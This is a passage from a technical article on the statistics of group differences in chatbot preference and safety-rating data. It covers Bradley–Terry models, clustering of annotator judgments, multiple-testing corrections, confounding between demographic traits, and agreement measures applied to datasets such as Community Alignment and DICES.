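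Researchers can avoid most of this confusion by reporting each group's slope or win rate, with an interval, beside the p-value. In the original example, the first group chose the feature 56% of the time (95% interval 53 to 59) and the second 50% of the time (47 to 53). The gap was 6 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.4. With ten times the data, the interval for the gap would narrow to between 4.6 and 7.4. These figures also show that the first group slightly prefers the feature and the second is indifferent, so a chatbot that used the feature would please the first group a little without displeasing the second. The p-value would have been the same if one group had chosen the feature 53% of the time and the other 47%, even though the groups would then have had opposite preferences.

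### Students, models and exam questions

Statisticians were comparing the preferences of different groups of judges long before chatbots existed, many of them by extending the Bradley–Terry model. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews this work and uses a study of 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics as its running example. The students compared six European business schools in pairs and said where they would rather spend a term abroad. 186 students preferred London to Paris, 91 preferred Paris and 26 had no preference.

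If a student's fluency in French raised every school's score in such a model by the same amount, it would cancel out of every comparison, as general severity does. A characteristic can affect choices only if it raises some schools' scores more than others', so the model needs a separate effect of the characteristic on each school, equivalent to a group offset on a slope. *Modelling the effect of subject-specific covariates in paired comparison studies* (Dittrich, Hatzinger and Katzenbeisser, 1998) analysed preferences for European universities in this way and found that the rankings were "dramatically different for different groups of students". Separate rankings for each group are easy to interpret and give information that a p-value doesn't.

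Analysts usually have to choose the groups beforehand, and a badly chosen age band can hide a difference. Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis (2009), in *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*, choose the boundary from the data instead. They showed 192 people aged 15 to 77, half of them women, photographs of six contestants on a German modelling show and had each person compare the contestants' attractiveness in all 15 pairs. They then tested whether the scores were stable across age, gender and the answers to three questions about the show. Their test is related to the likelihood-ratio test but requires only the smaller model. It checks whether people's deviations from that model vary systematically with the trait being tested.

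Age made the clearest difference (p = 0.0008), followed by having watched the latest season regularly (p = 0.007) and gender (p = 0.02). The other two questions made no detectable difference. The best age at which to split the sample was 52. Among the younger people, the 35 who had watched the season regularly clearly favoured one contestant. Men and women differed enough to justify a further split only among the younger people who hadn't watched regularly. Testing gender alone would have missed this structure. Strobl and colleagues corrected these p-values for testing five traits. Without that correction, the p-value for gender would have been about 0.004.

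Educational testers use the likelihood-ratio test to look for exam questions that are harder for one group than for equally able candidates from another, a problem they call differential item functioning. They predict whether a candidate answers correctly from the candidate's overall score, then check whether adding the group improves the fit. Here the group does need its own intercept, because a question can be harder for one group at every level of ability. When many candidates take an exam, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so testers commonly also require a difference to reach a minimum size before they act on it.

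### Demographic differences in Community Alignment

Movva and colleagues applied the test to all 31 features and five self-reported traits. They list 17 feature-trait combinations that were significant after a Bonferroni correction. The last column below uses a stricter correction, explained after the table.

| Trait | Feature | p-value | Passes for all 155 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Prose instead of lists | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes |
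| Country | Prose without an outline or letter template | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Yes |
| Country | Traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| Country | Gradual preparation before taking action | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| Country | Emphasis on sustainability | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | No |
| Country | No emphasis on technological solutions | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | No |
| Education | Prose instead of lists | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | Yes |
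| Education | Practical suggestions, no philosophical critique | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| Education | Cultural or spiritual reflections, not practical details | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| Education | No emphasis on technological solutions | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ | No |
| Gender | Prose instead of lists | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| Gender | Personal well-being, mindfulness and relaxation | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | No |
| Politics | Cultural or spiritual reflections, not practical details | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | Yes |
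| Politics | Emphasis on sustainability | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes |
| Politics | No emphasis on community or social relationships | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes |
| Politics | No emphasis on technological solutions | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | No |
| Politics | No discussion of food | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | No |

Movva and colleagues multiplied each p-value by the number of features, which corrects for testing 31 features but not for testing each one on five traits. The p-values in the table appear to be from before this multiplication. If they had already been multiplied, we would expect some to lie between 0.0016 and 0.05, and none do. Assuming they are the original p-values, correcting for all 155 tests lowers the threshold to 0.05/155, or 0.00032, and 11 of the 17 differences remain significant.

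The six that fail may still be real differences. If no groups differed on anything, 155 tests would produce an average of 0.25 false positives at the original threshold of 0.0016, and nearly eight with no correction. It is therefore unlikely that several of the 17 are due to chance, as long as the p-values are accurate. Bonferroni is designed to avoid even one false positive. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is designed to keep the expected proportion of false positives among the findings below 5%, and all 17 would pass it. A researcher choosing which differences to study further could sensibly keep all 17, but one who wants to publish a claim about a particular feature should prefer the 11.

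The missing sizes and directions are a bigger problem. The smallest p-value in the table is for politics and cultural or spiritual reflections, but it doesn't show whether conservatives or progressives like these reflections more. The difference might not even be between left and right. Zhang and colleagues offered five political positions and two ways of declining to choose one, "prefer not to say" and "I don't think of myself in this way". About 37% of Indian annotators and 26% of American annotators declined. If the test treated all seven answers as groups, it had six degrees of freedom, and a difference between people who gave a position and people who didn't could have made the result significant.

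Country is simpler because the English-only data should come mostly from the United States and India. With two groups there is only one offset to estimate, but its sign is still unknown. The letter-template result could mean that Indian annotators like formal templates either more or less than American annotators do.

The number of entries for each trait doesn't measure how much the trait matters either. Age has only one entry, although Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, found that age was the main demographic divide in people's chatbot preferences. Only 4% of Community Alignment's Indian annotators and 12% of its American ones are 55 or over, so a preference particular to older people would have to be strong to be detected.

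### Group differences and the slope spread

The 17 entries involve 11 features, including all five with the largest τ but only one of the five with the smallest. Preferences that vary a lot between individuals are thus more likely to differ detectably between groups, though there are exceptions.

Avoiding the subject of food is tied for the smallest τ but differs by politics. Using prose instead of lists has the largest τ and differs by age, education and gender, but it isn't listed for country or politics.

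These results are compatible because group differences are one part of the variation between individuals. The variance of the slopes, τ², is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between the groups' averages. If τ is 0.07, the standard deviation of the group averages is therefore at most 0.07, however small the p-value. A large τ allows large group differences but does not require any.

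We can roughly estimate how much of the variance lies between groups by working backwards from the p-values. We convert each p-value to its value of W and subtract the degrees of freedom, which removes the average contribution of chance. We then divide the remainder by between a fifth and a quarter of the number of comparisons, depending on how lopsided the choices are, to estimate the variance between groups. Community Alignment contains about 79,000 comparisons in English, so we assume the test used 80,000.

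For food and politics, W is about 18 or 22, depending on whether people who declined to give a position count as groups. The standard deviation of the political groups' slopes is then a little under 0.03. In the few pairs where food comes up, a group one standard deviation from the average would choose a response that avoids food two to three percentage points more or less often than average. The variance between groups is around 15% of the variance between individuals, which is itself very small. The estimate is also probably too high, because the result only just passed the threshold.

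For prose instead of lists, W is about 34 for age, 40 for education and 21 for gender (assuming four age bands, four levels of education and two genders). Each of these traits accounts for only about 1% of the variance in slopes, so people who share an age group, education level or gender disagree about lists almost as much as people in general do. A developer who set the format according to a user's age would be wrong about almost as many people as one who ignored age.

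The other strong results fall in between. Country accounts for about 5% of the variance for the letter template, and politics for about 9% of the variance for cultural or spiritual reflections. With half as many comparisons, all these shares would be about twice as large, so they are only rough guides. They also aren't corrected for dependence between one person's comparisons, which would inflate W.

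Prose is missing from the country results, which limits how much the two countries can differ on it. By a similar calculation, if half of the 80,000 comparisons came from each country, a gap of two or three percentage points in how often Americans and Indians choose prose over a list would have put prose in the table, so the observed gap must be smaller. The same assumptions imply a gap of about seven points for the letter template. The two countries therefore seem to agree closely on average about the most contested preference in the data, even though individuals within each country disagree about it.

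## When the test misleads: dependent judgments, noisy groups and confounding

The likelihood-ratio test treats every comparison as independent evidence about a group, even when the same person made many of them. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. If that annotator is an American who strongly prefers prose, all 67 choices pull the American slope toward prose, and the test counts them as 67 independent pieces of evidence that Americans prefer it. Neither of the two models that Movva and colleagues compare has a term for the annotator that would prevent this.

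Statisticians call this dependence "clustering", and it makes p-values too small. Groups can also appear to differ in taste when they actually differ in how randomly they choose, what they ask the chatbot about or how they understand the task.

### How much clustering inflates the statistic

Suppose a group has m annotators who make n comparisons each. The sampling variance of one annotator's slope is about s²/n, where s² is about 4 if the feature is standardized and the choices are fairly even. The annotators' true slopes also vary, with variance τ². The variance of the group's average slope is therefore

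$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}\right)$$

A test that treats all mn comparisons as independent leaves out τ² and in effect uses s²/(mn). The true variance is larger by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{n\tau^2}{s^2}$$

W is roughly the squared gap between the groups divided by the variance of that gap, so if the groups have the same average taste, W will be too large by this factor on average.

With 67 comparisons per annotator, the factor is about 4 for prose instead of lists (τ = 0.42), 1.8 for the letter template (τ = 0.22) and 1.1 for avoiding the subject of food (τ = 0.07). If two groups had identical average tastes, a test at the 5% level would give a false positive 32%, 15% and 6% of the time, respectively. At the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0016, the false positive rate for prose would still be about one in nine. These figures are rough calculations from the published τ values, and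 Movva and colleagues don't report them. The test understates uncertainty most for the features that divide individuals most, which are also the ones researchers are most likely to examine for group differences.

In the earlier example, one group chose a feature in 56% of 1,000 comparisons and the other in 50%, so W was 7.23 and the p-value was 0.007. If each group's comparisons came from 20 annotators who made 50 each, and τ was 0.42, the factor would be 3.2, W would fall to about 2.3 and the p-value would rise to about 0.13.

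Asking the same 40 people for more comparisons would hardly help. If the gap stayed the same, W could not exceed about 3.3 (p = 0.07), because the result would still depend on which 20 people happened to be in each group. If 1,000 people in each group had made one comparison each, W would be about 6.9 (p = 0.009). Testing for group differences therefore requires many annotators, while estimating τ requires many comparisons from each, so a study with a fixed budget has to compromise.

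### The same mistake in sociology

Sociologists make this mistake when they study whether the relationship between two individual characteristics differs between countries. *Why You Should Always Include a Random Slope for the Lower-Level Variable* (Heisig and Schaeffer, 2019) uses the example of education and fear of crime, which might be more closely related in more developed countries. Each country supplies many individuals but has only one level of development, just as each annotator supplies many comparisons but has only one nationality.

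Heisig and Schaeffer simulated 15 countries with 500 people each and fitted models with and without a separate random slope for each country. With the random slopes, the 95% confidence intervals for the effect of a country's development on its slope contained the true value about 95% of the time. Without them, coverage fell to 82% when development explained 95% of the variation in slopes between countries, 31% when it explained half, and 13% when it explained a tenth. By the earlier estimates, traits explain only a small part of the variation in slopes in Community Alignment, which would suggest poor coverage. But annotators make far fewer than 500 comparisons each, so the problem should be milder there.

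All of the simulated models had a separate intercept for each country, so intercepts alone don't solve the problem.

Heisig and Schaeffer also estimated 30 such effects in survey data from 28 European countries. Adding the random slopes reduced the t-ratio, an estimate divided by its standard error, by 42% on average. For a comparison of two groups, W is roughly the square of the t-ratio, so a 42% fall in the t-ratio divides W by about three. Of the 28 studies of such effects that the *European Sociological Review* published between 2011 and 2016, 17 left out the slopes.

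The correction can matter a lot when there are few annotators. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students judged pairs of short stories by different models and preferred GPT-5's story to GPT-4o's in 60% of 140 judgments. If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 68%, and we could conclude that readers prefer GPT-5. The researchers instead fitted a model with random effects for both the student and the pair of stories, and their interval runs from 43% to 78%, which includes 50%. Across all the pairs, individual students' preference for models trained to reason ranged from 37% to 80%, so the result depended heavily on which seven people took part.

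### What happens to the published differences

Ten of the 17 group differences that Movva and colleagues list concern features with a published τ. The table gives the p-value recalculated from each W after dividing it by its inflation factor. The calculation assumes 67 comparisons per annotator, four age bands, four levels of education, two genders, two countries and five political positions.

| Feature | Trait | τ | Published p | Adjusted p | Below 0.0016? |
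|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of lists | Age | 0.42 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.03 | No |
| Prose instead of lists | Education | 0.42 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.02 | No |
| Prose instead of lists | Gender | 0.42 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | No |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | Country | 0.22 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| Emphasis on sustainability | Country | 0.22 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.009 | No |
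| Emphasis on sustainability | Politics | 0.22 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes |
| Practical suggestions, no philosophical critique | Education | 0.22 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0012 | Yes |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | Education | 0.21 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.006 | No |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | Politics | 0.21 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes |
| No discussion of food | Politics | 0.07 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.003 | No |

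None of the three differences on prose passes, although their published p-values are among the smallest. The education result would pass only if annotators made fewer than about 37 comparisons each. The differences may still be real, since p-values of 0.02 or 0.03 are weak evidence for them, but it would be wrong to present them as well established.

The adjustment is approximate. Choices between prose and lists are lopsided, so s² is probably closer to 5 than to 4 for that feature. The factor is then 3.4, and all three results still fail. Assuming 67 comparisons per annotator may understate the inflation, because about half of the annotators in Movva and colleagues' version of the data have at least 100 annotations, and prolific annotators contribute most to the inflation. With 100 per annotator, only two of the ten results would pass: the letter template by country and cultural or spiritual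 reflections by politics. Both would also pass the stricter threshold of 0.00032 for all 155 tests.

### Three ways to correct for clustering

The most direct remedy combines the random-slopes model with the group offset:

$$\beta_a \sim N(\beta + \delta_g, \tau^2)$$

Each annotator now has a slope that varies around the average for their group. The likelihood-ratio test can then compare this model with one in which every δ is zero but individuals still differ. The analysis could also be done in two stages. Movva and colleagues already do the first, which is to estimate each annotator's slope b_a and its standard error s_a. The second would compare the groups' average slopes, giving each annotator a weight of 1/(τ² + s_a²). An annotator with 1,000 comparisons would then count for more than one with 50, but not 20 times as much.

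A second remedy is to bootstrap by annotator. The analyst draws annotators at random from each group, with replacement, until the new sample has as many people as the original group. The sample includes all of each person's comparisons, and someone drawn twice counts twice. Repeating this a few thousand times and re-estimating the gap each time shows how much the gap depends on who took part. Movva and colleagues use this method for the error bars in their personalization experiment, so they could easily use it for the group differences too.

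The third remedy is to shuffle the group labels between annotators. Each person keeps all their choices but gets, for example, somebody else's gender label, and the analyst recalculates W. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles in which W is at least as large as it was with the true labels. Because the shuffles keep each person's choices together, they show how large W tends to be when people's tastes vary but are unrelated to gender. With 1,000 shuffles the p-value can't go below about 0.001, so a threshold of 0.00032 requires several thousand.

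Bootstrapping and shuffling also correct for other kinds of dependence within one person's data. In Community Alignment, for example, an analyst can turn one choice among four responses into three pairs, but all three come from a single decision. Keeping each person's data together prevents the pairs from counting as independent evidence.

### Groups that choose more randomly

Suppose two groups have the same tastes but one chooses less carefully. Its choices will be closer to 50–50 on every feature, so all its slopes will be closer to zero, and a test on any one feature may show a difference between the groups.

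We can see why if we model a person as adding up how much they like each response's features, plus some random influence such as a lapse of attention, and picking the response with the higher total. The regression estimates only the ratio of the strength of their tastes to the size of the random influence. If two groups have the same tastes but the random influence is 25% larger in one, every slope in that group will be 20% smaller.

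*Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) describes this problem for logistic regression in general. The random part includes everything the model leaves out, so a group can look noisy because its members care about unmeasured features. Allison warns that two common approaches, fitting a separate model for each group and adding group offsets to a shared model, can both lead to invalid conclusions.

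Allison's example is the promotion of biochemists to associate professor. In the estimates, which Williams (2024) reproduces in a handout, the coefficient on duration, the time a person had been in the job, was 1.91 for men and 1.41 for women. The women's intercept was also about three-quarters the size of the men's. We would expect this pattern if time in the job mattered equally to both and women's promotions depended more on things the model omitted, so the larger coefficient for men may not mean that each additional year helped them more.

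Disagreement within a group also shrinks its pooled slope. Suppose two groups both have an average slope of −0.37 on prose, but τ is 0.42 in one and 0.20 in the other. If z is about 2.5 in size when the feature is present, as assumed earlier, a pooled regression would give slopes of about −0.31 and −0.35. This gap could be mistaken for a difference in average taste, when the first group only has more people at the extremes. Allowing τ to differ between groups in the random-slopes model would avoid this mistake.

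With only one feature, we can't tell a noisier group from one with a weaker taste. With many features we can compare three models:

- In the first, all groups have the same slopes.
- In the second, each group multiplies all of the slopes, including the one for length, by a single scale factor.
- In the third, each group has its own offset for every feature and for length.

For two groups and 31 features, the second model has one more parameter than the first, and the third has 31 more than the second. If the second fits much better than the first but the third adds little, the groups probably differ in noise. If the third fits much better than the second, the groups differ in at least some tastes. The comparison still has to allow for clustering. *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (2009) describes a broader family of models for such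 comparisons.

A scale factor can't distinguish weaker preferences from more noise. A group that cares 20% less about every feature makes the same choices as a group with 25% more noise. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to predict choices, but someone who wants to know whether a group's members have weak preferences needs other evidence, such as how often people repeat their choices.

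Nobody has published this comparison for Community Alignment, but the list of significant differences gives some clues. Noise shrinks large slopes by more than small ones. If men and women differed only in noise, practical suggestions (average slope 0.39) should differ by gender at least as clearly as prose (−0.37), but they aren't on the list for gender or for age. The letter template differs by country although its slope is only −0.25, while prose and practical suggestions, which have larger slopes, don't. Avoiding food has an average slope of 0.02, so shrinking it by a fifth would change almost nothing, and noise can't explain why it differs by politics.

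The differences by education are more doubtful. Three of the four features that differ by education are among the five with the largest published slopes, as we would expect if less educated annotators chose more randomly than others, or less randomly. But sustainability and the letter template aren't among the four, even though their slopes are similar to that of cultural reflections, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

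In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for traits that predict how inconsistently people rate the harmfulness of similar prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the variation. This makes large differences in noise between groups less likely, although the study can't rule out small effects, and rating harm is a different task from choosing a response.

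### Groups that overlap

Age, gender, education, politics and country are related to one another, so a difference between groups defined by one trait can come from another trait. In Community Alignment, 74% of the Indian annotators are under 35, compared with 42% of the Americans. If each country supplied half of the annotators, Indians would make up 64% of those under 35 but 26% of those aged 55 or over. The letter template seems to differ by about seven percentage points between the two countries. That alone would create a gap of almost three points between these two age groups, even if age made no difference within either country.

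The 17 published differences may therefore include the same difference more than once. Technological solutions appear under country, education and politics, and sustainability appears under country and politics. Indian annotators are less likely than Americans to call themselves left-leaning (18% against 33%) and more likely to have no schooling beyond secondary school (15% against 8%), so a difference between the countries alone could produce all five entries. This is less likely to affect the results for prose, because the two countries hardly differ on prose.

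An analyst can separate the traits by including offsets for all of them in one model, then removing each trait in turn to see whether the fit gets worse. The analyst can instead test age, gender, education and politics within each country. A test that shuffles labels would then swap them only between annotators from the same country.

Age can still confound comparisons between countries in the subsets that Zhang and colleagues balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They matched each subset to targets for its own country, and the countries have different age profiles. In the balanced subsets, 67% of Indians and 40% of Americans are under 35.

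Whether to adjust for other traits depends on the purpose. A developer who knows only a user's age would want the unadjusted difference, since it best predicts what people of that age choose. A researcher who says that age affects preferences needs the adjusted difference.

Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment in two waves, in April and May 2025 and then in September and October, and used the second to recruit people from underrepresented groups. Movva and colleagues say that their copies of the datasets date from May 2025. If that includes Community Alignment, they tested only the first wave, in which the groups were more unbalanced than the final figures suggest. Analysts who use both waves should check that differences between groups aren't due to when the data was collected.

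### Groups that ask different questions

Annotators wrote every prompt after the first in each conversation, and many of the first ones too. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, 26 of them on opening prompts. Even if all 26 opening prompts had come from the fixed list, the annotator would have written the prompts for the other 41 comparisons, about three-fifths of the total.

Groups, like individuals, can appear to have different tastes because their prompts differ. Suppose everyone picks prose over a list 70% of the time when asking for personal advice and 20% when planning something. One group asks for advice in half of its prompts and the other in 30%. The first group will choose prose 45% of the time and the second 35%, a ten-point gap even though both groups have the same preferences for each kind of prompt. Correcting for clustering doesn't remove this gap, because it would persist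 however many annotators took part.

As with τ, the simplest check is to use only the opening prompts from the fixed list. Annotators from different groups saw the same responses to these prompts, so any peculiarity of a response affects both groups. But these prompts cover a narrower range of subjects. Zhang and colleagues told the model that wrote them to avoid politics, health and human rights, among other topics, so this check would miss a difference that appears only in political conversations. An analyst who wants to keep the other prompts could sort them by topic and let each feature's slope vary by topic.

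A difference between groups that comes from their prompts is still useful to developers, but they should adapt the chatbot to the request rather than to the user's group. The chatbot already has the request, and it doesn't need information about the group.

### Country and language

Movva and colleagues tested only the English part of Community Alignment, which has about 79,000 comparisons. If the 672 American annotators each made an average number of comparisons, they supplied about 43,500, leaving about 36,000 from India. At the same average, about 550 of the 1,192 Indian annotators would have made those.

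Zhang and colleagues assigned each Indian annotator to English or Hindi according to which they knew better, so the half who worked in English were not chosen at random. The comparison is therefore between Indians who know English better than Hindi and Americans. These Indians may well differ from other Indians in education, region and familiarity with American culture. A difference between the two groups may not hold for India as a whole, and it could be smaller than the difference between Americans and Indians who know Hindi better.

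Including the other languages would add three countries, but each has its own language, so this wouldn't separate country from language. The responses may also differ between languages. Some of the chat models that Zhang and colleagues tested shifted toward tradition and security in Hindi. A French annotator who rejects a traditional response in French and an Indian annotator who accepts one in Hindi may be reacting to quite different texts.

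India is the only country in the dataset with annotators in two languages, so it offers the best available check on whether country or language matters more. If Indians working in English choose more like Indians working in Hindi than like Americans, country probably matters more. The check would be stronger if bilingual annotators had been assigned a language at random.

### Groups that understand the question differently

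Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If such readings differ between groups, the groups will make different choices even if they would agree under a shared definition. The measurement would then lack what psychologists call invariance, which means working the same way in every group.

Community Alignment avoids the word "helpful" and instead asks people to judge responses by their "personal preferences, values, and interests", but people can also interpret this phrase in more than one way. An annotator who cares about the environment might reject the advice to rent a formal outfit because it seems irrelevant, or choose it because it expresses their values. If people on the left and right differ in how often they take the instructions as asking them to express their values, the measured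 preference for sustainability would differ by politics partly because of how they understood the instructions.

Checking whether people are consistent doesn't reveal this, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will be very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend methods such as differential item functioning analysis, which educational testers apply to exam questions. In preference data, an analyst could compare people who have similar slopes on most features and check whether their group still predicts their slope on the remaining one. This would show which features the groups differ on, but not why.

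Annotators' explanations, which Community Alignment has for 44% of its comparisons, can help show why groups choose differently. If one group rejects sustainability as irrelevant to the request and another rejects it out of dislike for environmentalism, the explanations should show it. Interviewing a few people from each group as they work through the same comparisons would be slower but more reliable. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, personalization may be appropriate when values differ, but researchers should improve the question when interpretations differ.

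### Testing whether individuals differ at all

Researchers can also use a likelihood-ratio test to test whether τ is zero. The usual chi-squared distribution doesn't apply because τ² can't be negative, which puts zero at the edge of the possible values. If everyone has the same slope, sampling error makes the annotators look slightly too similar about half the time. The best estimate of τ² is then zero and the two models are identical, so W is zero.

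When τ² is the only extra parameter, W therefore follows an equal mixture of zero and a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The SAS manual *The GLIMMIX Procedure* credits Stram and Lee with working out such mixtures for models with random effects in 1994. The correct p-value is half the usual one, so if W is 3.0, it is 0.042 instead of 0.083. Ignoring the boundary makes this test too cautious, which is the opposite of the error from ignoring clustering in the test for group differences.

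The mixture is itself a large-sample approximation. A more reliable method is to simulate choices from a model in which every annotator has the same slope, keeping each annotator's actual number of comparisons, and count how often the simulated W is at least as large as the observed one.

This test is of limited use because few people would expect τ to be exactly zero. With 300 annotators and standard errors of 0.15, as assumed earlier, even a τ of 0.07 would be significant (p = 0.004), although it would hardly affect anyone's choices. An estimate of τ with a confidence interval is more informative. The test is also a poor guide to whether to include random slopes when comparing groups. In Heisig and Schaeffer's simulations, omitting the slopes could produce badly overconfident results even when a likelihood-ratio test favoured the model without them.

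### A recommended procedure

1. Choose the features, traits and group boundaries before looking at the results, and set the significance threshold for the total number of tests.
2. Fit a model in which annotators' slopes vary around their group's average. Report the gap between groups as a difference in win rate, with a confidence interval.
3. Check the p-value by shuffling group labels between annotators, within countries if the trait is not country.
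4. Fit all of the features together and test whether separate offsets fit better than one scale factor per group.
5. Add the other traits to the model, then repeat the test on prompts that all of the groups saw.
6. For any difference that remains, compare the reasons that people in each group give for their choices.

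## Evidence from items that many people judge

If members of two groups judge the same items, a gap between the groups can't come from differences in what they asked about. Researchers can also see disagreement directly as split votes instead of inferring it from regression slopes. The drawback is that the same number of judgments covers far fewer items. Most datasets of this kind contain safety ratings instead of choices between responses, so they provide only indirect evidence about preferences.

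### Measuring agreement

Suppose two groups of three raters decide whether each of four conversations is safe or unsafe.

| Conversation | "Unsafe" votes in group A | "Unsafe" votes in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simplest measure is the share of raters who gave the most common answer, which is 100% for the first and last conversations and 67% for the other two. Another is entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of votes for each answer. It is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.69 for an even split between two answers, and 0.64 for the two-to-four splits here.

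Neither measure allows for agreement by chance. If 95% of all ratings are "safe", two people who answer at random in those proportions will agree 90.5% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed share of rater pairs that disagree about the same item, and D_e is the share expected if the ratings were assigned to items at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, each of the four conversations has 15 pairs of raters, which makes 60 pairs in total. Eight pairs disagree about each of the two middle conversations, so D_o is 16/60, or 0.27. There are 10 "unsafe" ratings and 14 "safe" ones, so two ratings drawn at random differ 51% of the time. Alpha is therefore 0.47.

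To find out whether groups have their own perspectives, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, compare alpha within a group with the same statistic for pairs made up of one member and one outsider, which is called cross-replication reliability (XRR). Their group association index (GAI) is the ratio of the two:

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{within}}}{\text{XRR}}$$

Within group A, 2 of 12 pairs disagree, against an expected 53%, so alpha is 0.69. Across the groups, 12 of 36 pairs disagree, against an expected 49%, so XRR is 0.31. The GAI is 2.2. It would be near 1 if members agreed with outsiders about as much as with one another, and below 1 if they agreed with outsiders more.

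Prabhakaran and colleagues test the GAI by shuffling the demographic profiles between raters. Of the 20 ways to pick three of the six raters here as group A, four give a GAI of at least 2.2, so the p-value is 0.2. With so few raters, even a large GAI is weak evidence of a group difference.

### DICES and its raters

The best-known dataset of this kind is DICES (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot older than ChatGPT into saying something unsafe. One part has 990 conversations and 173 raters in the United States and India, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. In the other part, 123 American raters each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers dropped 19 of these raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label.

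Raters in the second part answered 16 questions about different kinds of harm, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a verdict of unsafe. About 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. The majority of raters disagreed with a safety expert on 34% of conversations, and nearly all of these were conversations that the expert judged unsafe and the majority judged safe.

Alpha was low, at around 0.17. With those proportions of verdicts, this means two raters agreed on about 57% of conversations, compared with 48% expected by chance. The table shows Prabhakaran and colleagues' results for some of the groups in the second part.

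| Group | Raters | Alpha within group | XRR with others | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| White raters | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |

No gender or age group had a significant GAI on its own, and Latine raters were the only racial group that did. When raters were divided by both race and gender, White men agreed with one another unusually often, mainly because they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, while White women agreed with one another less than with everyone else. Analyzing White raters as a single group hides both patterns because it averages them.

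These results come from very few people, though, including nine White men and nine Asian women. Most of the significant results for race and gender combined are no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests. Which racial group agreed most also depends on the measure. It was Latine raters by alpha, but White raters by entropy or the size of the largest vote.

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) combined both parts of DICES, for a total of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters. They fitted Bayesian multilevel models, which allow for clustering by giving each rater and each conversation an intercept. Bayesian analysis also allowed them to estimate the probability that there was a difference between men and women (89%) and that the difference was large (38%).

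Race alone made no clear difference either, but race and gender together did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to do so. A single category of "Asian women" would have combined these two groups despite their opposite differences from White raters.

Adding the intersections made the model only slightly better at predicting new ratings, and the share of variance it captured stayed at 60.4%. Some estimates are very uncertain. Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as comparable White raters to say "unsafe", but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, and there were only ten Indigenous raters in total. Age had a strong effect, but its direction is unclear because Homan and colleagues write in their results that older raters gave fewer "safe"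 ratings, but in their discussion that younger raters were more likely to say "unsafe".

Homan and colleagues found an age effect and Prabhakaran and colleagues didn't, but these findings may be compatible. If a group rates everything slightly more severely, its average rating will differ, but its members may still agree with outsiders about as well as with one another.

In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. About 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Each person rated the conversation once, so clustering isn't a problem, and a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.02. But Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, and among 350 conversations we would expect about seven gaps this large by chance even if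 Black and White raters had identical views. The history of lynching is a better reason to believe this gap is real than the p-value is.

### Later datasets and re-analyses

Later researchers tried to recruit more evenly. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) recruited 23 to 25 people from each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity for a dataset of 1,000 prompts and AI-generated images. Each person rated about 50 images, so each image has roughly one rater from each combination. That is too few to compare the combinations on a single image, but it allows fairly even comparisons across all the images.

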